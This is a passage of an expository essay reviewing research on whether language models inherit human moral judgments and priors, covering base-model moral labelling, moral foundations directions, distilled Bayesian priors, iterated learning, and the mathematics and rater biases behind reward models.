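The base model supplies the probabilities. If a change to the labels raises the score, the algorithm keeps it. Sometimes it also keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre set of labels. The labels should settle on a distinction the model can easily apply consistently. The researchers use human labels only afterwards, to check whether that distinction was the moral one.

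It mostly was. The researchers tested four base models on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, and the algorithm's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Asked directly, the smallest Llama model had been barely better than chance. On another benchmark, ETHICS, the results depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | With the algorithm | Mistral 7B, asked directly | With the algorithm |
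|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% | 86% | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | 52% | 60% | 49% | 60% |

The utilitarian result is awkward for the inheritance argument. Despite the name, these questions ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, for example playing hide and seek with a little brother who giggles every time, or playing it with one who gets tired enough to nap without whining. Pleasure and displeasure are where an evolved prior is least controversial, yet these are the questions on which the models did worst. The fairest reading is probably that the questions are subtle, since both afternoons sound nice. Even so, agreement on whether it is wrong to feed the neighbour's dog expired meat doesn't guarantee agreement on what feels better. (The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did manage 82%.)

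Both benchmarks were also public before these models came out, so some test items may have been in the training data. The people who wrote and labelled the ETHICS scenarios were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, so a high score means that a model agrees with them. Still, the study is good evidence that a base model can contain many moral judgments before anyone rates its answers.

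### Five kinds of moral concern

A single scale from wrong to right leaves out why something is wrong. Moral foundations theory, an influential but disputed account of human morality, distinguishes concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and links each to a different problem our ancestors faced. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five concerns in seven base models and in the post-trained version of each.

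Their method resembles the one for the rating scales. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, along with others in which someone only breaks a social convention. The direction for a foundation is the average activation for its scenarios minus the average for a contrasting set. They then ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and checked whether posts about, say, loyalty fell further along the loyalty direction.

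They did so for all five foundations in all seven base models, but some of the differences were small. The researchers report only that each direction would rank a relevant post above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Authority generally stood out most and loyalty least.

Post-training changed these directions differently across developers. It made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral, but it made all five less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires an existing moral structure. That supports the Cosmos Institute's claim that post-training selects among values the model has learned from text.

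The researchers also pushed the models' activations along each direction while the models filled in a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 cases, the score for the corresponding foundation rose or fell roughly in line with the size of the push. So the directions play a part in producing moral answers, although filling in a questionnaire is very different from acting on a value.

The study shows that text contains enough information to tell the five concerns apart, but not that the models have inherited five evolved foundations. The researchers chose the five categories and wrote or selected scenarios to fit them, and a model that had read enough about any five well-defined topics would probably separate those too. Critics of the theory also doubt that the foundations are innate and that these are the right five.

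Models also weigh the concerns differently from people. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave a similar questionnaire to models from most of the major developers and compared their answers with those of a nationally representative sample of people. The models differed from the people and from one another, and the more capable ones differed more. If models simply absorbed human values, and did so better as they improved, we would expect the more capable ones to differ less. Post-training may be responsible, since developers deliberately train their assistants to have particular values.

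### What ChatGPT keeps in a story

All of these studies measure judgments. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested something closer to the memory biases in human storytelling by putting ChatGPT through the same kind of transmission chain. They took the material from five earlier experiments with people and had ChatGPT shorten each story, then shorten the result twice more. They ran five chains per experiment, using the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023.

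In all five experiments, ChatGPT favoured the same sort of content as people had:

- A story about a flight to Australia lost its good events (an upgrade to business class) faster than its bad ones (a neighbour with a nasty cold). When a man took an old woman's bag, ChatGPT usually turned him into a thief.
- In a product report, the warning that a running shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles outlasted the news that the fabric might smell. This preference for threats was the strongest effect of all.
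- An affair between a student and a professor survived better than the student's waking up late.
- Details that fit gender stereotypes survived better than details that didn't.
- In two invented creation myths, negative, social and biologically strange details (hairs that turn into spiders) had an advantage over the rest.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield essentially make the inheritance argument. A language model's bias can't have evolved, because the model has no ancestors who died from ignoring threats. But human biases may have evolved, and they determined which stories lasted long enough to reach the training data. This makes the study the most direct test so far of the whole route from evolved bias to model behaviour.

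ChatGPT may instead have learned what people expect of a good summary, which only partly overlaps with what people remember. The researchers asked for summaries, and in the shoe experiment the report was for a friend who was thinking of buying the product. Someone with no bias toward threats would still mention the sprained ankles first. ChatGPT had also been through post-training, so the biases may not all have come from predicting text.

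Two differences from the human results suggest that ChatGPT was not simply copying the way people remember. In the human experiment on stereotypes, details that broke the stereotype survived better in the early steps of the chain, and details that fit it survived better only later. With ChatGPT, the details that fit the stereotype survived better from the first step. People also remembered gossip no better than other social information, while ChatGPT clearly retained more of the gossip. The researchers warn that the results may not hold for other models, and the version they tested is now nearly four years old.

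### Evolved or only cultural?

The evidence so far shows that models pick up human evaluations, but much less of it bears on where those evaluations came from, because a model learns Victorian table manners and a fear of snakes from text in the same way. Some of what models learn is plainly recent. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models would affirm the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for 213 groups of people, from nationalities to the poor. The base models failed to affirm them about 12% of the time when asked directly, but only about 4% of the time with the labelling algorithm. The idea that everyone has the same rights is hardly an ancestral instinct, yet the algorithm drew it out of the models as readily as the judgment that poisoning a dog is wrong.

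Comparing models trained on different languages should help, for the same reason that comparing societies does. The flower and insect result can't settle this alone because, as *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) points out, the analysis covered only English.

Hämmerl and colleagues applied the moral direction to separate models of Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese, and to one model trained on all five languages. The separate models scored the same set of actions similarly, with a correlation between 0.86 and 0.92 for every pair. We would expect about this much agreement if all five cultures shared a prior about killing, stealing, loving and thanking.

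But the models' agreement could have sources other than a shared human nature. The researchers translated the verbs and questions from English and trained every model further on translations of the same English sentences. Most of the actions were also ones that few societies could disagree about. Agreement on them, like agreement on norms against murder, might reflect what any society needs in order to function.

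A second experiment in the same study casts doubt on the method. The researchers scored the statements in a moral foundations questionnaire and compared the results with surveys of people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. The models' scores differed between languages, but not in the ways people's answers differed between countries. Many of the differences were mistakes. The multilingual model scored "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison", positively, presumably because "Gift" looks like the English word "gift". It also gave high scores to many German sentences about strangling people. An earlier study that Hämmerl and colleagues cite used other surveys and also found very little correlation between models and national opinion.

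This weakens the first result too. If the method can't detect known cultural differences, its failure to find large differences over killing and stealing is weak evidence that there are none. The models were also small by current standards, and newer ones have largely overcome their trouble with negation and word meanings, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

Another approach is to train models only on old text, as several groups have recently done, which rules out any influence from modern moral debates, psychology questionnaires or other chatbots. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of historical text with a cutoff of 1913. Its developers tested its knowledge of historical events and its language understanding, and found the latter reasonable. Researchers could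 give a model like this the word-association and moral foundations tests. Any patterns in its results that also appeared in those of a model trained on today's web would at least have persisted through a century of change.

Evidence on values from such models is still thin and points mostly to the influence of culture. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller one wrote about Jewish tavern-keepers spreading drunkenness, a standard antisemitic theme of the time. The larger one adopted the tone of a demographic study and made up the figures. Given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger model produced a birth notice. These are only a few samples, and the prompt invited the hostile ones, but they show how faithfully a model can pick up a prejudice from a particular time and place.

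*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used a model trained on text from before 1930 to study people's beliefs about the past. In a randomized experiment with 240 participants, those who talked to the old model became less inclined than those who talked to a modern one to think that people were more moral in the past. The experiment measured participants' opinions, not the model's values, but the result suggests that the old model did not seem morally exemplary to them.

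Even a good match between 1913 and today could reflect a shared tradition, because later English writers had read the earlier ones. A stronger test would compare models trained on old writing from societies that had little contact with one another, and would look for evaluations with no obvious practical use, like the fear of contamination in children's games. Finding enough text would be difficult, because TypewriterLM needed 54 billion tokens and the societies most useful for the comparison probably left far less, most of it written by a small literate minority.

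## Whether the model inherits the bias or only its results

Even a model that reproduces human judgments perfectly may lack the priors that led people to them. The difference appears in new cases, where priors affect how far the model generalizes from a few examples.

Suppose a new kind of harmful act appears, such as a cruel prank that a new gadget makes possible. Nobody condemns it the first three times people write about it. How likely is someone to condemn it the fourth time?

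A common way to write down a prior for this sort of question is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b). The two numbers work like imaginary past cases, a of them with condemnation and b without. After n real cases, k of them with condemnation, the learner's estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A learner with a Beta(8, 2) prior starts with an estimate of 0.8 that people will condemn a harmful act. After three cases without condemnation, its estimate is still about 0.62. A learner with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.2 after the same three cases. A third learner has only memorized that people condemn harmful acts 80% of the time, and it keeps answering 0.8.

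| Learner | Familiar act, condemned in 800 of 1,000 cases | New act, 3 cases, none condemned | New act, 30 cases, none condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) prior | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Flat Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Repeats the old average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The three learners would be practically identical in tests on familiar acts. With the new act, the Beta(8, 2) learner needs 30 uncondemned cases to fall to the estimate that the flat learner reaches after three.

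The average in a body of text therefore doesn't determine how far new evidence should move a model's estimate, but the spread around that average might. For example, a model might be trained on text about hundreds of kinds of harmful act, which people condemn 80% of the time on average. If the rate is close to 80% for nearly every kind, a prior like Beta(80, 20) fits, and the estimate for the new act only falls to 0.78. If people condemn most kinds almost always and the rest almost never, Beta(0.8, 0.2) fits better, and the estimate falls to 0.20. A model could in this way learn from the text how much weight to give three cases. But the prior it learned would reflect how norms vary across the corpus, and the people who wrote the corpus may have started with a different one.

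So data can in principle pass on a prior. Researchers have tried to do it with patterns, artificial languages and simple concepts.

### What descriptions of a pattern passed on

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) used 4×4 boards of red and white tiles in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*. They first collected boards that reflect what people expect a pattern to look like. A participant saw a board with one tile covered and guessed that tile's colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile covered, and so on. This procedure is closely related to iterated learning, and it should produce each board with a frequency close to its probability under people's prior. The researchers kept the 500 most probable boards.

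The researchers also needed boards with similar statistics that didn't come from human choices. They trained a small neural network on the human-made boards until it could predict a covered tile from the other 15 with over 99% accuracy. The network then made its own boards by the same process of covering and guessing. The two sets had similar average numbers of red tiles (8.4 and 7.4).

In the game played on these boards, a player sees one red tile and uncovers others one at a time, trying to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. A player who has a good sense of the likely pattern wastes fewer moves. The researchers trained artificial agents on human-made boards for a million games each, then tested them on new boards of both kinds. People did better on the human-made boards, but the agents did better on the machine-made ones, which they had never trained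 on.

This result is a problem for the inheritance argument. The agents learned from samples of a human prior, which is about as direct an exposure as one could arrange, and still acquired a different bias.

Kumar and colleagues then had the agents predict a description of the hidden board while playing. Between 9 and 12 people had described each board, and a language model had turned each description into a list of 768 numbers for the agent to predict. The researchers had other agents predict something else, to check whether any extra task would have the same effect.

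| What the agent also had to predict | Boards it did better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Text listing the row and column of every red tile | Machine-made |
| People's descriptions | Human-made |
| Programs that draw the board with basic moves | No significant difference |
| Programs that can also use learned shortcuts | Human-made |

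Predicting people's descriptions made the agents better at human-made boards but worse at machine-made ones, so it didn't simply make them better players. The language model that encoded the descriptions had learned from human text, but that can't fully explain the result, because the same model also encoded the lists of rows and columns, which didn't help.

Abstraction seems to be what helps. A person who writes "U shape" compresses a dozen facts about tiles into two words, and which patterns have short names depends on which ones people find natural. The programs with shortcuts support this reading. An algorithm derived the shortcuts from the boards without seeing anyone's descriptions, and they had much the same effect as the descriptions did.

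This is probably the best evidence that writing can pass on a bias that examples of behaviour do not. Moral vocabulary might work similarly. Someone who knows the word "bullying" can apply it to a new kind of prank, and calling the prank bullying implies that it is wrong. But nobody has run the experiment with moral vocabulary, and a 4×4 board is a very small environment. The agents also had to predict a description of every board they played, whereas a language model reads descriptions of situations, most of which it never has to deal with.

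### Distilling a prior on purpose

McCoy and Griffiths (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) wanted to explain how children learn a language from so little data. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, they started from a prior they had written down themselves. Their method has three steps.

They begin with a Bayesian model whose prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior favours languages with short rules. They then draw thousands of languages from this prior and some strings from each.

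The last step is meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A copy of the network is trained on a few strings from one language and then tested on other strings from it. The test errors determine how to adjust the original network's starting weights so that another copy would learn that language better. The procedure runs 25,000 times in all, each time with a new language, and only the starting weights carry over.

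McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages that it had not seen during this process. It learned them from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many.

They also trained both networks on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. The two networks scored nearly the same, 19.67 with the distilled prior and 19.75 without it. With a small network and one thirty-second of the text, the scores were 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. We would expect this larger gap from the Beta example, since data were scarce.

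The method has also worked for concepts. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) trained a neural network on 10,000 concepts sampled from the prior of a Bayesian model of how people learn categories. They then compared the network with people in a classic experiment. Participants learn to sort objects into two categories from nine examples, then judge all 16 possible objects. The network's answers correlated closely with people's (R² = 0.95). A network without the distilled prior gave every object the same 52% chance of belonging to the first category.

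Neither study shows that language models get a prior this way from ordinary text. McCoy and Griffiths found the method less effective for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, than for the LSTM, the older design they used. They also tried ordinary pretraining in place of meta-learning and report that it didn't work well for this purpose. In their view, pretraining gives a network information it can use later and affects how it learns only indirectly.

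### A prior or a head start?

Critics deny that even the deliberate method passes on a prior. The fullest version of the objection comes from Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that meta-learning gives the network only a favourable starting point.

A Bayesian learner weighs its prior, a distribution over hypotheses, against the data in every judgment. Going over the same data again doesn't change its conclusions, because this adds no new evidence. But if a network has only a good starting point, ordinary training keeps moving it towards whatever fits its examples, with nothing to pull it back towards where it started.

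The new prank can illustrate this. Suppose a learner starts at 0.8 and moves a tenth of the way towards zero, the rate of condemnation in the three uncondemned cases, each time it goes over them. After two passes it is at 0.65 and after three at 0.58, close to the learner with the Beta(8, 2) prior. After twenty passes it is at 0.10, while the Bayesian learner would still be at 0.62.

McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples, depending on the number of examples. Well and colleagues took one of McCoy and Griffiths's published networks and continued training it for about 55 passes on sets of 10 and 100 strings. They report overfitting on all 56 languages. The network kept improving on its examples, while its predictions for other strings tended to get worse. The effect was clearest for languages where few of the test strings had appeared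 among the examples. Two other training schedules made no real difference.

A defender could say that stopping early is part of the method. If training is short, the network can reach only hypotheses near its starting point, which amounts to a prior favouring them. McCoy and Griffiths cite a theoretical result that lends some support to this view. Well and colleagues answer that the result holds only under assumptions that don't apply here, such as linear regression. They also see no reason why the prior it implies should match the one McCoy and Griffiths set out to distil. And a fixed number of passes stops the network wherever it happens to be, without weighing fit against closeness to the start as a prior would.

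Well and colleagues also think the original test was too easy. It scored a network on the 25 most common strings of a language, many of which were usually among the training examples. So they tested whether the network had learned to count. In one of the languages, every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, and a network that has learned the rule will stop after the right number of Bs, however long the string is. They tried every length up to 1,000 As.

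| Training strings | Most As in any training string | Most As for which the network stopped correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

Beyond those lengths the network stopped too early, and by a growing margin. In a similar language with As, Bs and Cs, it failed somewhere between 15 and 82. The Bayesian model learns the rule itself and would be right at any length. An LSTM can in principle count perfectly, so the network's design probably doesn't explain the failures.

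The table is less damning than the critics suggest. The network had seen at most four As but could handle 51, which an ordinary network would not be expected to do from ten strings, so meta-learning clearly passed something on. But the network didn't learn the rule, and 10,000 times as much data didn't help it count any further.

In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) propose that meta-learning gives the network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, which it can then apply to new languages.

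If the network absorbs a preference for simple rules from its training languages, training it mostly on complicated ones should make it worse. Goodale and colleagues tested this by building a set of 5,000 languages and drawing on it with a preference for simple ones in some runs and for more complicated ones in others. The networks did equally well. They then tried meta-training on a single language, which would be a disastrous prior because it puts all the probability on one hypothesis. The network did at least as well as with 5,000 languages when that one language required counting or something similarly demanding, but meta-training helped little when the language was too simple to require such a mechanism. They also repeated the experiment with GRUs, a similar kind of network that can't count in this way, and meta-training didn't help them at all.

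That is strong evidence against the network copying its training distribution, at least for these languages. The evidence for counters is more indirect, because the researchers did not look for them inside the networks. They also did not test transformers.

If something similar holds for values, a model could learn the skills people use in moral judgment without the bias people start with. It might learn to keep track of who got hurt and whether anyone meant to hurt them. Those skills would help it learn new moral rules quickly, including bad ones as quickly as good ones.

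Another comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* (2025), says that it would be an important finding if a distilled prior helped a network learn English quickly, but that McCoy and Griffiths' simulations with English don't show this. McCoy and Griffiths gave Well and colleagues feedback on a draft of their critique but don't appear to have published a reply.

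Part of the disagreement is over words, since a good starting point is an inductive bias even if it isn't a Bayesian prior. Whether the bias lasts matters more for the inheritance argument. Later training can change or erase an evaluative leaning that exists only as a starting point, and developers do a good deal of training after pretraining.

### Learning from the prompt

Language models can also learn from examples in the text they are processing, without any change to their weights. The objection that longer training would gradually erase the effect of the starting point doesn't apply to this kind of learning, because it involves no further training.

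In a recent study of this kind, *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 150 billion tokens of artificial data, with no human writing. A different small random program generated each training sequence. The model therefore could not memorize any "language" and could predict the next symbol only by inferring from the sequence so far what sort of program was producing it.

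The researchers then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages. At first it needed about eight bits to encode each byte of text, the same as random guessing. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. So data alone can give a transformer a bias that helps it learn something it has never seen. People still influenced the choice of data, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich picked the settings for their random programs according to how well the results carried over to real languages.

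The model acquired expectations about the source of a sequence. In human writing, the sources are authors, so ordinary pretraining should likewise give a model a prior over what an author thinks. That prior would help the model guess how a columnist will react to the new prank, but it isn't the columnist's own prior about the prank.

The sort of conclusions a model trains on may also affect whether it learns how to revise a belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same language model on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, price and number of stops, and the model has to infer from the user's choices how much the user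 cares about each.

One version of the model trained on the flights that users actually chose. The other trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its reasonable but mistaken guesses in early rounds. On new problems, the version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' choices and 33% for random choice.

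We would expect the model with the Bayesian teacher to have some advantage, since the measure is agreement with that teacher. But it also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the teacher, it gave the teacher's second choice a 52% chance on average and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. The researchers could also read the user's likely preferences more accurately from the Bayesian-taught model's internal activations, and copying its beliefs into the other model somewhat improved that model's recommendations.

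A true answer is what the user wanted, which nobody could have known in the first round, whereas the assistant's guess is a reasonable conclusion from the evidence so far. In moral writing, a verdict on a scandal after all the facts are in resembles the true answer. An argument in which people give a first reaction, hear more and change their minds is closer to the assistant's guesses, so it should better teach a model how people revise their judgments. The flight study doesn't test whether a model would also learn people's starting beliefs, because the "prior" the researchers looked for inside the models was the belief after four rounds of evidence.

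### Measuring a language model's priors

Researchers can study language models' priors by giving the models and people the same problem with very few examples. In the Number Game, a player learns that 16 belongs to a hidden set and judges how likely other numbers are to belong to it. The set could be square numbers, powers of two, even numbers or numbers around 20, so the answer depends almost entirely on which sets the player finds natural.

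*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) compared several systems with the average ratings of eight people. GPT-4's own answers were "decidedly different from humans". Ellis also built a system in which a language model suggests possible sets in plain English and a prior weighs the suggestions. When the prior came straight from a small language model, the match with people was decent. When Ellis fitted the prior to human ratings, excluding the ones to be predicted, the match was very close. So learning from text supplied part of the human prior, and people's judgments on problems with few examples supplied much of the rest. Models newer than GPT-4 may match people more closely.

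Zhu and Griffiths measured GPT-4's priors by iterated learning, in which each answer is used to generate the next question. The answers should settle on the learner's prior if the learner samples them as Bayes' rule prescribes. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. If the answer was 80, they drew a new current age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again in a fresh prompt. Other tasks covered the running times of films, the reigns of pharaohs, the baking times of cakes, coins that might be biased, and how strongly one thing causes another. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task.

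The resulting priors looked much like those earlier experiments had found in people, though the comparison was partly by eye because some of the human results were available only as graphs. For causes, Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's answers to a separate set of questions. On most measures it predicted them slightly better than a flat prior did, with correlations of 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

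The strangest result came from the coin task, where GPT-4 seemed to expect coins that nearly always land the same way up. People had shown the same pattern, but Cui and Yu found an explanation that doesn't require a prior. Suppose the model simply repeats the proportion it sees. If it is told that 7 of 10 flips were heads, it predicts 70 heads in the next 100. The experimenter then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, which might give 8 heads, and the model predicts 80. The prediction keeps changing until a round comes out all heads or all tails, and then it stays fixed. A chain that starts at 7 heads ends at all heads 70% of the time, so a model with no prior would appear to believe strongly in biased coins.

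Cui and Yu's remedy is to start the chains from different numbers. A real prior will pull them all to the same place, while a model that only repeats proportions will end up somewhere that depends on the start. GPT-4o mini failed this test on coins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it, and its prior turned out to be centred on fair coins, which is a lot more sensible. On life expectancy, every model they tried passed. The method therefore seems to work for some models and some questions, as long as someone checks. (If people also tend to repeat the proportion they have just seen, the human result for coins has the same problem.)

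None of these experiments involves a moral judgment. They deal with tiles, strings of letters, flights, coins and lifespans, and a model could learn human expectations about all of them without sharing any human leaning about harm. A moral version of the coin task would be easy to set up. A researcher would tell a model how many of ten people condemned a new kind of act and ask how many of the next 100 would. The researcher would then draw ten new reactions at the predicted rate and repeat the question with the new count. Chains of these rounds would start at counts anywhere from zero to ten. Running the same chains with people would give a human prior for comparison. Even a close match would leave some doubt, because a model could accurately predict what people will condemn without being inclined to condemn anything itself.

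## What human ratings add and what they cannot settle

Ratings give developers a person's choice between two answers to the same question, which ordinary text rarely contains. A reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and further training uses those scores to shape the system's behaviour. Both steps depend on assumptions about how people choose.

### From a choice to a score

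Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score s, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If 75% of people prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 75% also prefer B to a third answer, C, the gap between A and C is about 2.20. The formula then predicts that 90% would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them.

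Developers usually build a reward model by modifying an existing language model to output a score. Training adjusts its weights to lower −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the choice a person made. Suppose A wins three out of four comparisons with B. The average −ln P is 0.69 if their scores are equal and 0.56 if A's score is 1.10 higher. It rises to 0.80 if the gap is 3, because that gap gives A's one defeat a very low probability. Training therefore settles on a gap near 1.10.

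Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model gives A 20% and B 80%, and A's score is 1.10 higher. With β at 1, A rises to 43%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 69%. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the old model in the place of the prior, so the Cosmos Institute's phrase "normative prior" describes this stage of training quite literally.

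Raters often disagree. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares people's preferences for written and spoken answers, cites earlier work that found 73–77% agreement for summaries but only 63% for helpfulness and harmlessness. If every pair of answers split people 75 to 25, two raters would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Such a split could mean that every rater leans towards answer A but sometimes picks answer B, or that three quarters of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B.

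The Bradley-Terry gap is 1.10 either way. If the old model found A and B equally likely and β is 0.2, the new model will produce A 243 times as often as B. So a quarter of the raters could hold a firm, consistent view that almost never shows up in the assistant's answers.

### What raters bring with them

The formula treats raters' departures from the scores as random. But a bias that most raters share doesn't cancel out, and the reward model scores it favorably, as if it were a value.

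*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots' answers, lists several such biases. People respond to an answer's style as well as its content. An answer's opening can influence them more than the rest, and they may think better of an answer that arrives quickly. They also tend to favour answers that agree with them.

Raters also seem to like text that sounds familiar. Psychologists have long found that people come to like things they have met before, and that they judge easily read statements to be truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They modelled the reward as

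reward = true usefulness + α × ln(probability of the answer under a base model) + noise

The researchers used a base model's probability as a measure of familiarity, since such a model has learned what text usually looks like. To hold usefulness fixed, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both ±0.07. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that if a base model assigns one answer's tokens twice the probability of another's on average, raters should prefer that answer about 60% of the time when both are equally correct.

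Two equally correct answers may not be equally useful. A clear, grammatical answer is both more probable and more helpful than a garbled one, so part of the estimate may reflect a sensible preference for helpful answers.

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect when many answers are equally good. If only familiarity separates the scores, the training formula becomes

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

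Suppose a base model uses one opening for a story 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time, and α is 0.2. The more common opening's share rises to 69% if β is 0.2 and to 88% if β is 0.05. These values are invented. Zhang and colleagues' estimates use an average per token, so they can't be put directly into this formula. Even if raters saw no difference in merit between the openings, their ratings would still strengthen whichever one the model already produced more often.

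Raters' preference for familiar openings is plausibly an evolved bias that reaches a model through their ratings. But which openings seem familiar depends on what the raters have read, and someone who grew up on fables will recognize different ones than someone who grew up on detective novels.

Collecting more ratings only measures the biased preference more precisely, but changing the prompt can make a model's answers more varied. When Zhang and colleagues asked post-trained models for five answers with their probabilities, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with a plain request. With the same kind of prompt, a model that had kept answering "California" or "Texas" when asked for a US state produced a spread close to the states' frequencies in a body of training text. So post-training mostly hides the variety learned in pretraining rather than removing it.

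Raters may not be responsible for most of the narrowing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models through training. The models first imitated example answers and then learned from comparisons by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that doesn't use a separate reward model. As measured by a model from the other family, the trained models' stories were less surprising than the base models' stories, by 7–9% per token for one family and 24–25% for the other. Almost all of that drop came from imitating examples, before any training on comparisons.

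The researchers also had each model judge pairs of stories. After training, the models wrote more predictably, but no model's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point, and the data make a rise of more than about five points unlikely. A model can apparently adopt a style without coming to prefer it. The study used only ten writing prompts, and it would be worth repeating with larger models.

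*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that post-training doesn't always reduce variety. Some models' output ends up more varied than the text it is supposed to match, and when variety does fall, the training stage that causes the drop differs from model to model.

### Reward models don't start blank

A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma models. They gave each one 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing instead, and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary.

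The researchers then checked how the reward models ranked words from psychologists' lists of words about "agency", such as "success" and "skills", and "communion", such as "love" and "friends". Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. These differences were of medium size (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). In one case, the same developer had used the same preference data for both, and the top-ranked answer was still "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

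The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the reward models weren't simply favouring certain words wherever they appeared. Results were less consistent for word lists based on the five moral foundations. Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher as answers to "the greatest thing", but of these three only care clearly reversed for "the worst thing".

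The same split between agency and communion appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models themselves, including versions with no post-training. To see whether ratings would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. How much remained at the end depended on the amount of data:

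| Reward models compared | Comparisons used in training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained, but more data helped |
| Llama and Gemma | About 106,000 | Mostly overcome |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

The other group used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may explain why such a large amount of data had so little effect.

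The base model therefore influences the assistant twice, as the starting point for training and through the reward model's scores. This supports the Cosmos Institute's view that evaluations learned in pretraining persist. It gives less support to the idea that those evaluations simply reflect human nature. Llama and Gemma both learned from vast amounts of human writing, yet they still had different priorities after training on raters' choices between the same answers.

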